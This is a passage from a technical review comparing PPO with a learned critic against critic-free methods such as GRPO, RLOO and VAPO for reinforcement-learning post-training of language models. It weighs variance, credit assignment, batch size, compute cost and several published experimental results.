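| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 for all | 0 for all | 0 for all |
| 2.00, 2.01, 1.99, 2.00 | 0, 0.013, −0.013, 0 | 0, 0.01, −0.01, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

The last row could come from a reward model scoring four nearly identical summaries. A difference of a hundredth of a point is probably noise, but after the division it changes the policy more than the difference between right and wrong in the first row. Wei and colleagues warn that with continuous rewards, standard deviations can vary by orders of magnitude between groups, so they focus on Dr. GRPO in their simulated control tasks, where the rewards are continuous. The same concern applies to RLHF because reward models also give continuous scores.

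### One advantage for every token

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. For short responses, this is less harmful than it seems. Suppose all four responses begin "The capital of Australia is", two continue with "Canberra" and earn 1, and two continue with "Sydney" and earn 0. The advantages are 2/3, 2/3, −2/3 and −2/3, which cancel on the five shared words in the first update. That update therefore changes only the probabilities for the last word, which is the word that determines the reward.

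Long solutions to the same prompt usually diverge within a few words, and after that the rewards and penalties on their tokens no longer cancel. If a solution goes wrong at token 1,500, the 1,499 sound tokens before it get the same penalty as the mistake. If a solution recovers from a mistake and succeeds, the mistake gets rewarded. These errors average out over many prompts, because sound steps appear more often in successful solutions, but the policy needs more responses to learn from.

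Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems at various points and sampled 32 continuations from each point. The success rate often stopped changing well before the end of the solution. The tokens after that point have true advantages near zero, yet they get the same advantage as the tokens that decided the outcome.

Their remedy still uses no critic. It trains on an opening portion of each response, chosen at random, and weights each token by the inverse of its chance of being included. A token with a one in four chance counts four times as much, so the average update before clipping is the same as with full responses. This saves memory and compute during the policy update, but it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens any more accurately.

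How much a team loses by dropping the critic also depends on how much the critic's predictions vary within a response. At λ = 1, a critic that predicts the same value at every token gives every token equal credit, just as sampling several responses per prompt does, but it requires a second network.

### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Reward-model scores almost never tie exactly, but rewards that can only be 0 or 1 often do. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k attempts all get the same reward is pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ.

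| Success rate | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 90% or 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 99% or 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

A trainer can discard groups whose responses all get the same reward and sample other prompts, but this wastes the compute used to generate those responses. A critic doesn't need rewards to differ within a group. If it predicts 0.9 for a problem, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 0.1 and a single wrong one gets −0.9.

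### When extra responses cost more than a critic

Sampling several responses per prompt does not always require generating more text. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts once or 32 prompts 16 times. Both take about the same amount of generation, but the second covers a narrower range of prompts. Grouping increases the total amount of generation if the policy then needs more responses to reach the same quality.

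Let g be the cost of generating and scoring one response, u the cost of training the policy on it, and c the cost of the critic's work on it. Training with a critic is cheaper overall if the group method needs more than

*1 + c / (g + u)*

times as many responses. In the mathematics runs with a timed critic, c came to about 48% of everything else, so the threshold was about 1.5. For command-line agents, where generation took up most of the time, PPO used 22–41% more GPU time per attempt, which puts the threshold between 1.2 and 1.4.

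An agent may also wait for a program to run, pay for calls to an outside service or need another model to judge its work. These raise g but not c, so the threshold moves toward 1. In such tasks, the critic is worth using even if it saves only a modest share of the attempts.

Wei and colleagues found a much larger saving at small batch sizes. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against GRPO's 342. The estimate excludes processor time for the sandboxes where the agents ran commands, and GRPO would also have used about four times as much sandbox time.

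Groups cause another problem in asynchronous training, where generation and training run at the same time. An agent might finish one attempt in two minutes and another in forty, and the trainer can't compute a group's advantages until the slowest attempt ends. By then the policy has changed, so the early attempts come from an outdated version. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses one attempt per prompt and a critic. Its method, SAO, updates the critic more often than the policy and freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

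A critic used this way has to be accurate from the start of training. *Li²SAO* (2026), a later variant of SAO for mathematics and tool use, reports that the SAO researchers found that poor initial value estimates were a major bottleneck and that extensive value pretraining was essential.

### The argument from low variance

Ahmadian and colleagues make the best-known case against the critic in preference training. A critic reduces variance, but they argue that a language model has little variance to reduce after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Unlike a robot policy that starts from random weights, such a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their view, the small reduction in variance therefore doesn't justify the bias a critic introduces.

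A token with two options shows why concentration helps. If the policy picks one option with probability p, the squared gradient of the log-probability averages p(1 − p), using the same softmax as in the earlier examples. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a response made up mostly of near-certain tokens adds little noise per token.

To test the argument, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They ran PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with λ. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, because clipping affected less than 5% of the loss terms on average.

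The reward falls as λ falls, which is good evidence against bootstrapping in this setup, but there are two possible explanations. Variance may be low, as Ahmadian and colleagues say, or the critic may be inaccurate. A lower λ gives more weight to the critic's later predictions, so an inaccurate critic would also produce this pattern. Comparing the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo value estimates would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

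### Win rates on human preferences

In their main experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues used the Llama model on HH and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both HH and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. The reward models learned from human preferences. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses with the reference summaries or with the responses people had preferred. The win rates in percent were:

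| Method | Learned critic | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 and no clipping | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

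RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but removing the critic accounted for little of the gain. With Llama, moving from PPO to λ = 1 without clipping added 20.3 points while keeping a learned critic. Replacing that critic with a running average of past rewards added another 3.0 points. On the other two tasks, removing the critic added 0.3 and 1.5 points.

The critic therefore made little difference as a baseline in these runs. Most of PPO's deficit on the Llama task came from using the critic's predictions for later states. Sampling several responses per prompt improved results further but required more generation at each step.

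PPO's score with Llama also seems to come from a failed run. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the policy gradient at λ = 1 and about 60 for RLOO. A critic that underestimates reward would shorten responses in this way whenever λ is below 1, although the researchers don't test this explanation. The short answers may also have put PPO at a disadvantage with the judge.

The argument about variance may not carry over to longer responses. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the simple policy gradient that grows in proportion to the response's length, when each response earns one reward between 0 and 1. The variance could therefore be a hundred times as high for responses of 6,000 tokens as for responses of 60. In the ByteDance experiments on competition mathematics, a policy λ of 1 did clearly worse than 0.95 or 0.99, the opposite of what Ahmadian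 and colleagues found on short dialogue.

### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes it as a critic-free way to cut the cost of training. Hwang and Kim cite the same paper for the view that a critic uses a lot of memory and compute and often makes training unstable.

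The strongest argument for GRPO was its success in DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length from having its answers checked. Wei and colleagues say that open-source work began moving away from critics with this model. They attribute the shift to lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliability of learned value estimates.

DeepSeek-R1 showed that a team can train a strong reasoning model without a critic. It did not show that a good critic would have done worse, which would take two runs with the same policy, data and compute, one with a critic and one without. Removing the critic network also saves memory, which is a reason to drop it whichever method learns better. The complaint that critics' value estimates are unreliable was fair at the time, but value pretraining and λ = 1 targets have since made critics more reliable.

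### VAPO and a λ that depends on length

ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) makes the most ambitious case for a critic. It argues that methods with a critic can ultimately perform better than those without one, because an accurate critic can identify which step made a solution fail. The experiments trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics, with a program computing the reward.

They kept value pretraining and separate λ settings from VC-PPO, and made the policy's λ depend on the length of the response, l:

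*λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)*

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which measures how many tokens ahead the advantage extends. The formula sets this distance to αl, a fixed fraction of the response length. In the main runs α is 0.05, so the fraction is 5%.

| Response length | λ | Distance ahead | Outcome's weight 100 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.8 | 5 tokens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
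| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 50 tokens | 0.13 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 500 tokens | 0.82 |
| Any length, fixed λ | 0.95 | 20 tokens | 0.006 |

Even so, the outcome's direct weight at the first token is tiny. It is close to e^(−1/α), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, in a long response and even smaller in a short one. VAPO therefore depends heavily on an accurate critic, which fits its results without value pretraining. Later studies chose larger values of α. At 0.5, one of the settings Wei and colleagues tested, the weight is about 0.14.

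VAPO's average score on the 2024 AIME, over 32 attempts per problem, was 60.4, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. The researchers also removed one component at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
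| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between ordinary PPO and VAPO, so the components depend on one another and no single loss measures a component's share of the gain. But the three changes to the critic and λ have the largest effects (the clipping change nearly ties with the smallest of them), which supports the earlier diagnosis of why PPO failed.

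VAPO still samples responses in groups. Each batch held 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and spreading the same 8,192 responses over 8,192 prompts lowered the score by 5 points. VAPO attributes the benefit of grouping to the contrast between good and bad responses to the same prompt. The result suggests that repeated sampling helps even when a critic supplies the baseline.

### How far VAPO beat the critic-free methods

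For comparison, the VAPO paper gives scores of 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model and 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method that builds on GRPO. VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps. The paper describes the experimental settings as identical, but it compares new VAPO runs with scores the other teams had already published.

The comparison with DAPO is more informative because VAPO borrowed DAPO's higher clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens. VAPO also adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which a critic-free method could also use. Without that loss, VAPO scores 54, and its lead over DAPO shrinks from ten points to four, or about one problem on the AIME.

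The performance of critic-free baselines also depends on tuning. Verma points out that DAPO reported a far lower score, and a collapse, for a plain version of GRPO. Comparing a carefully tuned critic with plain GRPO will therefore make the critic look better than it is. This happened with VC-PPO, which scored far above its own GRPO run but only slightly above the score DeepSeek had reported.

Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), another critic-based project, took the simpler approach of running PPO with λ = 1, which trains on actual returns and uses the critic only as a baseline. The VAPO paper describes its performance as only comparable to that of GRPO and DAPO. Similar performance is plausible because, at λ = 1, neither the critic nor the group biases the first update on a batch, and they differ mainly in how much noise they remove.

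### A critic with one response per prompt

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested the main practical argument for a critic, which is that it lets the policy learn from one response per prompt. To find out why training becomes unstable, they first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 100%. A program checked the answers.

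PPO failed this test even at λ = 1, where its reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when the researchers changed only the clipping rule, from a limit on the probability ratio to a limit on the change in probability. A ratio limit of 0.2 lets a token with probability 0.001 change by at most 0.0002, but lets one with probability 0.9 rise to 1. Some of the instability that people attribute to critics may therefore come from the policy's update rule.

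At λ = 0.99 training became unstable again, and this time the critic was involved. It predicted values below 0 and above 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. The researchers passed its output through a function that cannot leave the reward's range:

*V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)*

Here z is the network's raw output. With rewards of 0 and 1, a z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of 10 gives about 0.97. This fix requires a known reward range. A reward model's scores have no natural limits, so a team using this fix for RLHF would first have to clip or rescale them and allow for the KL penalty.

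They also stopped whitening the advantages. Late in training, when nearly every response succeeds, accurate advantages might be around 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to about 1, so the policy keeps making large updates based mostly on noise. In the small test, skipping the whitening gave similar training rewards and better scores on new problems. On a larger set of problems, the gain was modest.

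The final method uses a length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.4 and trains the critic on actual outcomes. In the larger experiments, Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO, which sampled 16 responses per prompt but used fewer prompts, so the total number of responses was the same. Both methods used the same clipping rule. The critic-based method did better with 40,300 mathematics problems and responses of up to 24,000 tokens. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and about equally well with the other.

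One of their experiments comes closer to preference training. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored answers to open-ended prompts against a written rubric. The critic-based method learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

The critic is used only during training, so it can also receive information that the policy must not have. Giving it the reference answer sped up learning on the large mathematics set, though on the small set it also made overfitting worse. Giving it the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy. Human preference data usually has no reference answer.

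Qi and colleagues compare methods using the same number of responses, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the critic's extra computation and memory. Their results show that training with a critic can achieve as much or more per response, which matters most when responses take a lot of time or compute to generate.

### Batch size and the direction of the update

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for why some studies favor critics and others don't. They describe each method by its alignment c, which says how closely its average update points along the true gradient (1 is perfect), and its noise scale ν, the variance of the update from one response relative to the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B responses, the expected alignment of the actual update is about

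*c / √(1 + ν/B)*

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the update's expected alignment above c. Suppose a group method has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while a biased critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, the expected alignment is 0.16 for the group method and 0.24 for the critic. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.85 and 0.76. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 responses.

The team measured these quantities only in simulated control tasks, where the formula predicted the alignment accurately. In a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. So on longer tasks, a group method needs larger batches to match one with a critic.

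The language-model results follow the same pattern. On math problems with checked answers, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per batch, but GRPO matched or beat it with 1,024 and 4,096. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 attempts, and the two methods tied with 2,048. The command-line agents were trained only once per setting, and the critics in both experiments had access to reference answers or hidden tests, which made rewards easier to predict.

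If this account is right, two careful studies can disagree about critics just because one used bigger batches. A critic would also be worth using only for teams that can't generate many responses per update, or whose tasks are so long that even a large batch is noisy.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Reward | Policy | Response length | Responses per prompt | Tuning of the weaker method | Result |
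|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Model of human preferences | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 7B | About 17–61 tokens on average (Llama) | 2 or 4 for RLOO | λ and clipping varied for PPO with Llama | RLOO ahead of PPO by 7–32 points |
| *VAPO* | Program | Qwen2.5 32B | Long reasoning | 16 for VAPO | None; scores published earlier | VAPO 60, DAPO 50, GRPO 47 |
| Qi and colleagues | Program | 1.5B | Up to 24,000 tokens | 1 with critic, 16 without | Same clipping rule and number of responses | Critic ahead |
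| Qi and colleagues | Program | Two Qwen3 30B models | Up to 12,000 tokens | 1 with critic, 16 without | Same as above | Critic ahead on one, level on the other |
| Qi and colleagues | Model judging by rubric | Qwen3 4B | Not stated | 1 with critic, 16 without | Same as above | Critic faster, similar final result |
| Wei and colleagues | Program | Qwen2.5 3B | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 16 for GRPO | Same policy objective and learning rate | PPO ahead in small batches, GRPO level or ahead in large ones |
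| Wei and colleagues | Hidden tests | Qwen3.5 4B | Up to 65,536 tokens in total | 16 for GRPO | Same policy objective and learning rate | PPO ahead in small batches, level in large ones |

The first two comparisons are the most confounded. RLOO and PPO differ in λ, clipping and the number of responses as well as in the critic, and VAPO was compared with other teams' published scores. The studies by Qi and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues isolate the critic better, because the methods compared within each study share a policy objective. Of these two, only Wei and colleagues also compare the methods by compute.

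Only one row describes an experiment that used a reward learned from human preferences. That experiment is also the oldest, has the shortest responses and relies on GPT-4 instead of people for the final judgment. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* extends that line of work to sixteen RLHF algorithms. The DVPO paper also compares PPO and GRPO on preference data, scored mostly by GPT-4. Their results were close, and each was ahead on some models.

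The evidence against critics comes from short responses and human preferences, while the evidence for them comes from long responses and checked answers. Length and reward type change together, so it isn't yet known which one determines whether a critic helps. Length is probably the cause, since the noise grows with length and a critic's predictions don't depend on the source of the scoring rule. But reward type may also matter, because a reward model can be exploited in ways that a correct checking program can't, and a method that raises the score faster may also exploit the reward model sooner.

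### Present practice

Wei and colleagues say that open-source projects mostly train without a critic, and Hwang and Kim say that RLHF increasingly relies on critic-free methods. The 2026 work on agents has revived interest in critics, but publishing a method doesn't prove that a company trains its products with it. For example, ByteDance's researchers got good results from a critic in VAPO, but that doesn't show whether the company uses one to train its commercial models.

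Less is known about how the companies with the strongest closed models train them. OpenAI described its critic for InstructGPT in 2022, but that is weak evidence of how it trains models four years later. None of the comparisons above covers the training of a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't show whether these companies use a critic, how many responses they sample per prompt, or whether they use different methods for human preferences and for checked tasks.

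An algorithm's name also wouldn't be enough to tell whether a company trains with a critic. GRPO has no critic but uses PPO's clipped objective, so a company that uses GRPO could truthfully describe its training as a form of PPO.
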